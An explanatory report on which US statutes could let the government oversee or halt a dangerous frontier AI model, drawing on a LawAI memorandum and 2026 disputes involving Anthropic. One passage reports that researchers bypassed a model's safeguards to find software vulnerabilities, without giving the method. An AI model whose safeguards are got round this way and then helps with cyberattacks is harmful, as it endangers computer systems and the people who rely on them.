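# The Institute for Law &amp; AI on US legal authority in an AI emergency

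## The institute and its survey of existing federal powers

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent think tank that studies the legal problems artificial intelligence creates and advises governments, academics and companies about them. Part of its work is to examine what the US government could do about a dangerous AI system under existing statutes. Congress has never given an agency general power to license or shut down frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Officials who wanted to act quickly would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as those on wartime production, foreign trade, false advertising and nuclear secrets.

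LawAI began in 2019 at Harvard Law School as the Legal Priorities Project, which studied pandemics and institutional design before narrowing its focus to AI, according to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. Christoph Winter, an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, co-founded and directs it. Its core staff grew from 20 to 28 in 2025, by LawAI's count.

LawAI's publications do not always state the institute's position. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a California policy group, Weil, Arnold and Bullock note that, despite the title, the opinions are their own and not the institute's. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, also writes first-person commentaries on its site.

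The institute's broadest survey of federal powers is *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a July 2024 working paper by Bullock, Van Arsdale, Mackenzie Arnold, Matthijs Maas and Winter. They went through every statute they thought could help. This report usually calls the paper the 2024 memorandum.

### Why an agency needs a statute

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. If it orders a company to do something outside those powers, the company can ask a court to throw the order out, even if the President signed an executive order calling for it. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that an executive order announces policy and tells officials what to do. But an agency action that would be legal under a statute can be illegal if only an executive order supports it.

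Disputes are usually over what an old statute means. Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, gives the example of a law that let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". The department applied it to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors of one horsepower or more were not small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough for the department to win under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*.

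The Supreme Court abolished *Chevron* deference in June 2024. Judges now look for the best reading of a statute and give weight to the agency's view only as far as it persuades them. The major questions doctrine further limits agencies that claim broad powers. The law firm McCarter & English quotes the Court's 2022 statement that a decision "of such magnitude and consequence" belongs to Congress or to an agency with a clear delegation from it. Requiring a federal licence to train frontier models would very probably count as such a decision, and so would some emergency orders. A narrow order to one company for a few weeks is more likely to fall outside the doctrine than a permanent programme for the industry.

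### What the memorandum asked

Bullock and colleagues measured each power against a regime they call AI Oversight, which has three parts:

- tracking and licensing the hardware used to make frontier systems ("AI Hardware")
- tracking and licensing the creation of those systems ("AI Creation")
- licensing their dissemination ("AI Proliferation")

The survey is deliberately broad. It includes powers that officials are unlikely to use, powers that would help only indirectly, and powers that would probably face serious problems in court. Its eleven sections present these powers in descending order of relevance. The institute estimates how likely the government is to use each one for oversight, using words instead of percentages to avoid suggesting more confidence than it had.

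The memorandum does not estimate whether any use of these powers would survive a lawsuit, on the ground that too much depends on the details of the order. Its phrase "reasonably likely" refers only to what officials would do and does not predict how judges would rule.

| Power | What it lets the government do | Likelihood of use for oversight, as of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (DPA) | Direct, fund and survey private industry for national defense | Surveys already in use; other uses reasonably likely |
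| Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Require licences to export items with civilian and military uses | Already in use; further use likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Restrict transactions with a foreign connection in a declared emergency | Already in use; further use possible |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or take over certain radio stations and electronic devices in an emergency | Unlikely |
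| Federal funding conditions | Attach rules to contracts and perhaps grants | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) powers | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices; study industries | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
| Foreign investment review | Block or unwind foreign investments | Unlikely directly; could help |
| Atomic Energy Act | Stop disclosure of nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
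| Copyright law | Penalise training on copyrighted works | Unlikely directly; could help |
| Antitrust law | Punish, or tolerate, agreements between AI companies | Unlikely directly; could help |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Sue to stop help with weapons development | Unlikely |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Control access to dangerous pathogens and toxins | Unlikely |

The authors conclude that these existing powers do not amount to AI Oversight, and that a complete regime would almost certainly take new legislation. They think this is mostly as it should be, because in the vast majority of cases a president should not create a licensing programme for a transformative technology without Congress.

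The survey concerns oversight in general, so its ranking of powers does not carry over directly to an emergency. An emergency order might apply to one company and one model for a month, but it has to take effect immediately, whereas a standing regime has to cover every developer for years. A power that needs months of rulemaking therefore ranks lower in an emergency, while a lawsuit that would be hopeless for regulating an industry might work well for stopping a single release. The survey helps here by separating "shovel-ready" powers from those that need new regulations first.

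Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, came closer to the emergency question a few months earlier. In *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, Rinehart (2024) looked for a legal basis for a government-ordered pause and found no clear provision in the DPA or the President's emergency powers for stopping a domestic AI system. Rinehart concluded that Congress would probably have to write one.

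Three situations make the differences between the powers easier to see. They are illustrations invented for this reference, not LawAI's own. In each, officials have just learned that a model is dangerous and want to stop it:

- A US company is partway through training the model in its own data centre. It has sold nothing and sent nothing abroad.
- A US company is selling access to the finished model over the internet, to customers all over the world. The weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay on its servers.
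- A US company has already published the weights, and strangers have downloaded copies.

### Federal money

Federal procurement is the highest-ranked power outside the DPA, export controls and the emergency statutes. The Procurement Act lets the President set policy for federal purchasing, and courts require only a "reasonably close nexus" between an order and the Act's aim of economical and efficient procurement. Bullock and colleagues think an order putting AI safety conditions into every AI-related federal contract would probably pass that test.

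Federal purchasing rules already require agencies to insert fixed clauses into certain contracts. A contract for refrigerators, for example, must include reporting duties about ozone-depleting chemicals. A clause that barred contractors from publishing any sufficiently advanced AI model before a government review would amount to a licensing requirement for every company that signed.

A company can avoid the conditions by declining to sign. To address this, the memorandum suggests forbidding contractors from doing business with companies that ignore the conditions. The authors call this approach novel and aggressive but expect courts to uphold it.

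In 2026 the Pentagon put roughly this kind of pressure on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but to loosen limits on a model rather than tighten them. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it on Pentagon work.

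The department had relied on two separate legal designations, and the courts split on them. In August a federal judge in California called one "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The vote was 2-1, and Anthropic said it was considering further review (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling is some evidence that judges will tolerate pressure on an AI company through its customers, but weak evidence for the memorandum's patch, because it rests on a different legal basis from the Procurement Act and covers only Pentagon work. CCIA, a trade association, objects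 in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what will count as a risk.

Ordinary civilian contracts now have an AI clause too, though it is far milder than the one Bullock and colleagues imagined. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, put it into effect on October 19, 2026. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the government may run its own tests on a model for safety and other qualities, and may stop using it temporarily at any time. The contractor must report any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails within seven days. An earlier draft was more favourable to the government, giving it a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", but GSA had dropped that by June, according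 to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

None of this would stop the training run or the hosted model, because the government can suspend only its own use. The law firm Wiley points out, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), that the clause does not apply where a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems. In an emergency, the useful part is the notice, through which officials might learn of a weakened safeguard within a week.

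The government's authority to impose conditions is weaker for grants than for contracts. The power to attach conditions to grants comes from the Constitution's Spending Clause, which belongs to Congress, so most of them would probably need legislation, according to the memorandum. A November 2025 ruling supports this view. A federal court in Rhode Island held that the Department of Transportation had acted unlawfully in requiring grant recipients to cooperate with immigration enforcement. It gave three separate grounds, including that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. Bullock thought a December 2025 executive order might fail in court for similar reasons, but warned that the broadband statute involved gives the government better defences. That order tells agencies to look for grants they can withhold from states with disfavoured AI laws. An emergency is also a bad time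 to litigate grant terms, and a frontier developer funded by private investment may not receive any grants.

### Consumer protection

The FTC can sue companies over "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before harm occurs. It can also act against a company that supplied the means for someone else's deception, which might cover a developer if criminals' misuse of its model was foreseeable.

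Bullock and colleagues treat the FTC's data security cases as a template for action against AI companies. Over several years the commission argued that careless handling of customer data was an unfair practice, and most of the companies it sued settled, accepting specified security measures and outside audits. Several settlements also made the company delete models it had built with illegally collected data. A similar campaign against AI companies that skip safety precautions could, case by case, come to resemble a licensing regime, though Bullock and colleagues consider it a stopgap.

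The deletion settlements are the nearest thing to a shutdown order in this part of the law, but they concerned how the companies got their data, not what their models could do. The companies also agreed to the terms, which may be more than a judge would impose on a defendant that fought. An unfairness suit over the hosted model is plausible because the model is a commercial product that consumers use. A suit over the training run would have almost no basis, because nobody outside the company has used the model. Deleting the developer's copy of the published weights would not affect the other copies.

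The FTC can also compel companies to hand over confidential business information for an industry study, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Officials trying to find out what a company is training may find this more useful than the power to sue.

This approach depends on the FTC being willing to take on the role. In 2024 the institute saw little sign that it was, and quoted commentators who thought unfairness law an "awkward tool" for national security risks. The 2025 executive order instead directed the commission to argue that its ban on deceptive practices overrides certain state AI laws. The end of *Chevron* is another obstacle. Bullock cited the provision on unfair and deceptive practices, whose wording dates from 1938, as an example of an old statute that would become harder to interpret broadly.

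### The long shots

The memorandum describes the remaining powers under the law as of July 2024. Each depends on a particular fact that may not be present in an emergency.

Foreign investment review requires a foreign investor. An interagency committee examines foreign investments in US businesses and can recommend that the President block or unwind them. Since 2018 it has also been able to review stakes too small to give control, if the business develops critical technology. Presidents had blocked six deals since 2012, all with Chinese investors, and three of the targets were in the chip industry. The review lets the President stop a foreign government from buying a stake in a frontier developer. It gives no one authority over what the developer does with its own money, so it does not help in any of the three situations.

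The Atomic Energy Act provides a fast remedy. The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against acts that the Department of Energy believes are about to violate the Act, and one violation is disclosing "Restricted Data", which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. A capable enough model might work out such data from public sources. The department could write regulations treating models that fail certain safety criteria as likely producers of Restricted Data, which would bring them under its existing permit system. The survey notes two possible objections. A court might find that the scheme restrains speech before it happens, which the First Amendment rarely allows. The government might also struggle to show that a developer had "reason to believe" its model would harm the United States. The scheme also would not cover a model that is dangerous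 only because it can break into computer networks, since that danger has nothing to do with atomic weapons.

The biological and chemical weapons statutes work similarly. Both prohibit knowingly helping others to develop such weapons, and both let the government sue to stop it. The chemical statute also covers "preparation". The government would argue that releasing a model known to be useful for making a pathogen or a nerve agent assists those who would make one. If officials had strong test results and the company had seen them, the knowledge requirement might be less of an obstacle in a particular case. But the government had never brought such a civil suit over a dual-use technology, and past prosecutions mostly concerned people who possessed, or supposedly possessed, the agents themselves. An injunction would also come too late for weights already published, because it would bind only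 the developer and not others who have copies.

The Federal Select Agent Program, under which the health department regulates transfers of dangerous pathogens and toxins, provides even weaker authority. The statute calls for "safeguard and security measures" to keep those agents from terrorists, and one could read that broadly enough to include AI models. The department reads it much more narrowly, and according to the memorandum, courts would probably reject a licensing regime based on the statute alone.

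The survey includes antitrust law because enforcers might choose not to apply it. If one AI company found a dangerous capability, it and its rivals could agree to pause together, but antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to stop work, and their lawyers would warn them of this. The FTC and the Justice Department could remove that fear by publishing guidance. In the case of the training run, this might be the quickest route, provided the company is willing to stop.

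The last possibility is that copyright litigation accidentally halts AI training. In 2024 OpenAI was defending suits over the pirated books and newspaper articles it had allegedly used as training data. Statutory damages run to $150,000 a work, and the dataset held more than 100,000 copyrighted works, so damages could in theory have exceeded $15 billion. A court could in principle also have barred OpenAI from training on copyrighted material, and if that had spread to other developers, large training runs in the United States might have stopped for a while. No official could order such a halt or choose its date. Bullock and colleagues did not expect Congress to let a halt last, but they were interested in what Congress might require in return, since a bill to restart training would be a natural place for a licensing requirement.

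## The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline, Covid vaccines and baby formula. LawAI's 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, ranks it first among the existing powers that might help oversee frontier models. Much of the Act's reach comes from its definition of "national defense", which Congress has widened several times. It now covers military programmes, energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

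Three of the Act's original seven titles remain. Title I lets the President put certain contracts ahead of others and distribute materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the President pay companies to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to demand information and a way for competitors to cooperate without breaking antitrust law. None of the three expressly lets the President license AI models or order a domestic developer to stop work, so any such use depends on how broadly a court would read the text.

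### Demands for information

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. It also covers record-keeping, inspection of premises and studies of what an industry can produce. The President has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly used it to survey defence-related industries. In November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what holds back 3D printing in defence work, according to Newsroom America. When Bullock and colleagues wrote the memorandum, BIS had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

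President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, used the Act far more ambitiously. It told Commerce to collect information from every company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a powerful general-purpose model that could threaten security. Companies had to report on:

- their training runs and how they secured them
- who held the model weights and how they protected them
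- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm

The order did not name the section of the Act it relied on. Bullock and colleagues inferred from the order's wording and Commerce's later statements that it was section 705. Companies had to start reporting by the end of January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Commerce had published no details of the requirement by July.

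In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from companies that were training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or planned to within six months, and from owners of very large computing clusters. BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal went no further. The revocation did not change section 705. In an emergency, officials could probably send a demand to a single company without first writing a rule, because the section allows subpoenas.

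### Production or restriction

Critics of Biden's order argued that the Act "is about production… not restriction". The memorandum calls both this argument and the claim that AI presents no national emergency "legally dubious". Nobody had sued over the order when the memorandum was written, so no court had considered either point.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, sets out the critics' case in detail. Mehra notes that the Act's declaration of policy directs agencies to ensure "the adequacy of productive capacity and supply", and that the measures the Act lists, such as stockpiling materials and developing substitutes, all increase supply. Mehra also argues from the Act's definition of national defense. When a statute defines a term, that meaning is normally the only one, and any unclear words in the definition should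 keep their ordinary sense. "Emergency preparedness", for instance, would mean things like warning systems, stockpiles and fire-fighting.

Mehra also argues from past practice. Presidents have mostly used the Act for tangible shortages in a crisis, whereas Biden's order dealt with speculative future dangers and harms such as job losses that have no direct link to national security. But the history is not uniform enough to support this argument. By Mehra's own count, presidents exceeded the Act's scope at least three times in recent years, when they used it to keep meat plants open, plan for future pandemics and speed up baby formula production.

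The production objection seems weak against section 705, because a demand for information does not restrict anything and studying an industry's capabilities is one of the section's stated purposes. Mehra also accepts that people may now understand national security to include protecting power grids and communication networks from cyberattack. If officials had test results showing that a model could shut down a grid, a demand for the developer's records would fit "critical infrastructure protection" much better than Biden's order did, since that order also mentioned fraud, discrimination and competition.

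Bullock and colleagues have their own doubts about Biden's order. Earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at one moment, while the order required reports indefinitely. President George H. W. Bush remarked in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into Americans' lives. The remark is not binding, but Bullock and colleagues take it as a sign of how unusual the order was. A single demand for information during a crisis would avoid most of these concerns.

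### Priorities and allocations

Under Title I, an agency can give a contract a priority rating, and the company must then fill it before any unrated order. The two ratings are DO and DX, and DX orders come first. BIS administers the regulations, known as the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Commentators have suggested that the government use the ratings to obtain cloud computing in a crisis, or to move its chip orders ahead of private buyers'.

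The allocations power is broader, at least on paper. It purports to let the President distribute materials, services and facilities in whatever way the national defense requires. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to turn Title I into a partial licensing regime:

- BIS could publish safety requirements and allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet them.
- The government could order companies that fall short to put other work ahead of developing dangerous frontier models.

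Under either method, a company would run short of chips or its staff and machines would be busy with other work, so the government would not need to order it to stop training.

The memorandum describes this use of Title I as "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. Administrations have rarely used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War, perhaps partly because its scope is uncertain. The memorandum says they have not used it at all, but in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency relied on it to restrict exports of scarce masks, respirators and gloves, though the purpose was to relieve a shortage at home. The Biden administration never used the power during the Covid pandemic, and agencies used priority orders to get more masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. But guidance from the committee that coordinates these powers says they can be used against terrorism, cyberattacks,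 pandemics and catastrophic disasters. Frontier models may soon pose risks in all four categories, if the AI risk literature is right.

The regulations give some support to both sides of the production dispute. Under them, an allocation "directive" can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to stop using selected facilities, which is plainly a restriction. But they reserve allocations for cases where supply is too short to meet defence needs, or where priority orders alone would badly disrupt the economy. The statute sets similar limits. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the President must find both that a material is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

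These findings concern shortages. A president could probably make them for advanced chips that defence agencies were struggling to buy. It would be much harder to make them for a data centre whose only problem is that it houses a dangerous model, and a judge looking for the best reading of the statute would probably distinguish the two cases.

### Voluntary agreements and subsidies

The Act's text gives firmer support for a joint pause by AI companies. Section 708 lets the President consult companies and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defense. A company that acts under such an agreement has a defence against any civil or criminal antitrust suit. The memorandum suggests agreements to share information about dangerous capabilities, follow common safety standards, pause, or limit how fast training runs grow. This defence protects companies better than the antitrust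 guidance discussed earlier, because guidance from federal enforcers does not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

The President must first find that conditions exist which may directly threaten the national defense or its preparedness programmes. This condition is not hard to meet. President Trump made a finding in those words on June 11, 2026, in a memorandum about munitions and supply chains, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The Attorney General must also find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The main limit is that companies can refuse to join, and the company in the greatest hurry has the most reason to refuse.

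Title III authorises subsidies, loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments for industries the country needs. Before awarding a subsidy or purchase commitment, the President must determine that the product is essential to national defense and that Title III is the most cost-effective and fastest way to get it. The Biden administration used Title III in 2023 to support domestic production of circuit boards and chip packaging. Officials could attach tracking or licensing conditions to these contracts, for example requiring a chip manufacturer to report its buyers.

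Bullock and colleagues thought the available funds would limit this influence. Those funds may grow, since the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes a much smaller recent award of up to $150 million for oil refineries. Subsidies also take too long to stop a model, and developers can avoid the conditions by declining the money.

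Title VII could also help the government find people who understand the models. Section 703 lets agencies hire outside the normal civil service process and pay more. Section 710 allows a reserve of executives whom agencies can call up in an emergency, although no reserve units were active in 2024.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The government has come closest to using Title I on an AI developer in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. In its later complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic Sues Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Anthropic put the deadline at 5:01 p.m. and said the threat was to force "unlimited use" of its Claude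 models.

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the legal answer depended on exactly what the government was demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways". The legal publication Lawfare first ran the article, and LawAI republished it as a commentary.

At least three demands were possible. One was an order for the existing Claude on Anthropic's existing terms. That would be an ordinary priority order, which the company would have little ground to refuse.

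An order for the same model without the two contractual limits is harder to judge. The priorities regulations let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Anthropic could argue that its usage limits were such terms. The government could answer that they were policy choices about how the military fights, or it could have Commerce direct Anthropic to accept the order.

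The third possibility was an order for a modified Claude without its built-in safety limits. The company's position would be strongest against this order, because a supplier can object that it does not make the product the government wants. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said no government had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Dodge expected the government to lose if the dispute went to court, according to Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

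Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more guarded and did not predict who would win a legal dispute. Bullock told the Associated Press that the government might try to overrule a refusal, and that if neither side backed down, "it seems realistic that there would be litigation".

Anthropic refused, but the DPA threat was never tested in court. By Friday the administration had apparently dropped it, Lawfare reported, and it designated the company a supply chain risk instead. Observers had already pointed out that the two threats seemed inconsistent, since one implied that Claude was essential to national defense and the other that it was a danger to it. The court rulings on the designation leave the Title I question open. Anthropic has since asked the federal appeals court in Washington to reconsider its decision, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

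The episode is still relevant to an emergency shutdown. The Pentagon wanted a company to supply more, with fewer limits, which is much closer to the Act's traditional purpose than an order to stop. If lawyers doubted even that, an order using Title I to halt a training run would face more doubt. Political support for the Act, which Congress has to keep renewing, could also suffer. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that using the Act against American companies in this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported.

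### Expiry and reform

The 2024 memorandum gives September 2025 as the Act's expiry date. Congress did not extend the Act in time, and most of it lapsed for about six weeks. On November 12, the President signed a funding law (McGuireWoods Consulting, *Government Funding*, 2025) that moved the expiry date from September 30, 2025 to January 30, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2025).

Congress later moved the date to September 30, 2026, and then to December 11. It made the latest change in a single sentence of a stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The President signed that law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). As of December 5, 2026, the Act is therefore in force, with six days left. Government funding runs out on the same day, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported in late November that Congress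 still had to pass full-year funding or another stopgap. Either bill could extend the Act again.

If the Act lapsed again, the government would lose the Act's powers to issue priority orders, provide subsidies and, under section 705, demand information. Voluntary agreements would survive because the termination clause exempts section 708, which authorizes them. The Act previously expired in September 1990 and was not in force during the Gulf War. According to Mehra, President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to imitate some of its provisions.

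The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, a House bill, would end this run of short extensions by renewing the Act until September 30, 2031. It would also narrow Title I, which now lets the President use priorities when he or she "deems" them necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the bill, the President could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, and the existing requirements would still apply. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41-0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill as of August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service.

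The new condition would have made the threat to Anthropic harder to carry out, because the Pentagon would have had to connect a contract dispute to a declared emergency. It would be a minor obstacle in a real AI crisis, since the President can declare a national emergency by proclamation. The Congressional Research Service describes the change as affecting when the President may use Title I. The change would not settle whether a Title I order may require an AI company to stop.

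### The Act in the three situations

Section 705 is the most useful power over the company partway through training a model in its own data centre. Officials could demand training records and test results, and perhaps inspect the site, even though the company has sold nothing. Stopping the run would be harder. Withholding future chips would not affect those already installed. The government could place a priority order for the data centre's computing capacity, which would displace the training, but a company that has never sold computing could object that it does not offer the service. An allocation directive could apply to the facility more directly if the President could show a shortage. If the company is willing to stop and mainly fears that its rivals will continue, a section 708 agreement is the better choice, though it would take time to negotiate.

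The Act applies more easily to the hosted model, because the company already sells a service that the government can order. But a priority order only requires the company to serve the government first. Other customers would keep their access unless the order used up the company's capacity, and an order designed to do that would look like a pretext. The Pentagon's theory from February would not help much either. It would let the government set the terms on which it buys a model, but the danger here comes from everyone else's use.

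Officials cannot use the Act to take back the weights once they are public. They could use section 705 to ask the developer what the model can do and to ask US hosting companies for download records, which might help them find some of the copies. Title I would be more useful for the response, because agencies could put their orders for chips and cloud computing ahead of private customers' orders while they repaired the systems the model threatened.

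## Export controls and emergency declarations

Export controls let the government forbid something outright, which the DPA does not clearly allow. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them against two Anthropic models, and the company switched both off worldwide within hours. But export controls cover only what goes to foreign countries or foreign people. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has a similar limit. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act needs no foreign connection, but its wording fits AI badly.

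### How the export rules work

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), BIS lists more than 3,000 items with both civilian and military uses that need a licence for export to some or all countries. These items can be physical objects, software or data.

Export control rules define "export" broadly, as Bullock and colleagues explain in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Posting non-public data on the internet can be an export, and so can showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. Lawyers call the second a "deemed export" because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country.

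Software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely counts as "published", and the EAR generally do not apply to it. BIS therefore has little power over open-source software.

When Bullock and colleagues wrote their paper, the list covered advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, along with a narrow category of AI software for analysing drone imagery. They asked whether BIS could add model weights. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule adding the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and it has not enforced it.

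Other controls depend on who will use an item and for what. An exporter needs a licence for any item it has reason to suspect will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Americans also need a licence to "support" such work or the military intelligence services of certain countries. Support includes any service they know may assist such work or services.

BIS can apply these controls to a particular company by notifying it in an "is informed" letter that it needs a licence for a specified activity. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally comes before a new regulation. In August 2022, BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring licences to sell certain chips to China and Russia.

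### The First Amendment question

Bullock and colleagues thought the main legal problem with using the EAR on AI models would be the First Amendment. Suppose BIS decided that a model would help terrorists make biological weapons and forbade the developer to release it. The developer could call the order a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts have held that source code can be protected expression, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software.

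Model weights may be easier to restrict than source code, which programmers can read and learn from, so publishing it can communicate ideas. Bullock and colleagues describe weights as "purely functional" because they tell a computer what to do and convey nothing to a person. They present this as a stronger argument for the government, not as settled law, and scholars still disagree about when code counts as speech. The argument helps the government less if it wants to control a model's answers, which are mostly text that people read.

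The EAR mostly avoid free speech problems by exempting published material, which keeps university research and open-source code out of the licensing system. BIS can usually restrict unpublished proprietary software without facing a serious free speech objection. Some commentators argue that the rule on "support" could reach even open-source models, since it regulates what people do rather than directly restricting software.

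### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

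Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer.

The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic switched the models off for them too because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

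The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, the letter did little to keep the capability from foreign attackers, who could get it from other models.

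The restrictions lasted less than three weeks:

- **June 18:** Four members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce for its evidence and its legal basis, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).
- **June 23:** Legion LegalTech, a US customer with developers in Canada, sued the government.
- **June 26:** Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Its letter noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.
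- **June 30:** Commerce lifted the controls on both models.
- **July 1:** Anthropic restored access to Fable 5.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and prompt notice of serious bypasses. Anthropic never challenged the order in court, and Legion dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). That left the order's legality undecided.

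### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor whose article on the DPA LawAI republished, gave an early defence of the government's authority, though a qualified one. Rozenshtein, who is also Lawfare's research director, called the legal framework "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The probable basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. How well it supported the order depended on what exactly Commerce was controlling:

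- **The weights.** These fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees and not its ordinary users.
- **Dangerous outputs.** The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify.
- **Any use of the model.** Rozenshtein thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export at all. A ban this broad would need a further justification, such as evidence that the safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous outputs.

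Rozenshtein wrote this on June 15, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. Its text made the government's position harder to defend. The letter named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular outputs, so Commerce had not used the theory about dangerous outputs, which might have covered ordinary users.

One of the two provisions Commerce cited is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The members of Congress asked whether Commerce had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires before the department identifies such a technology.

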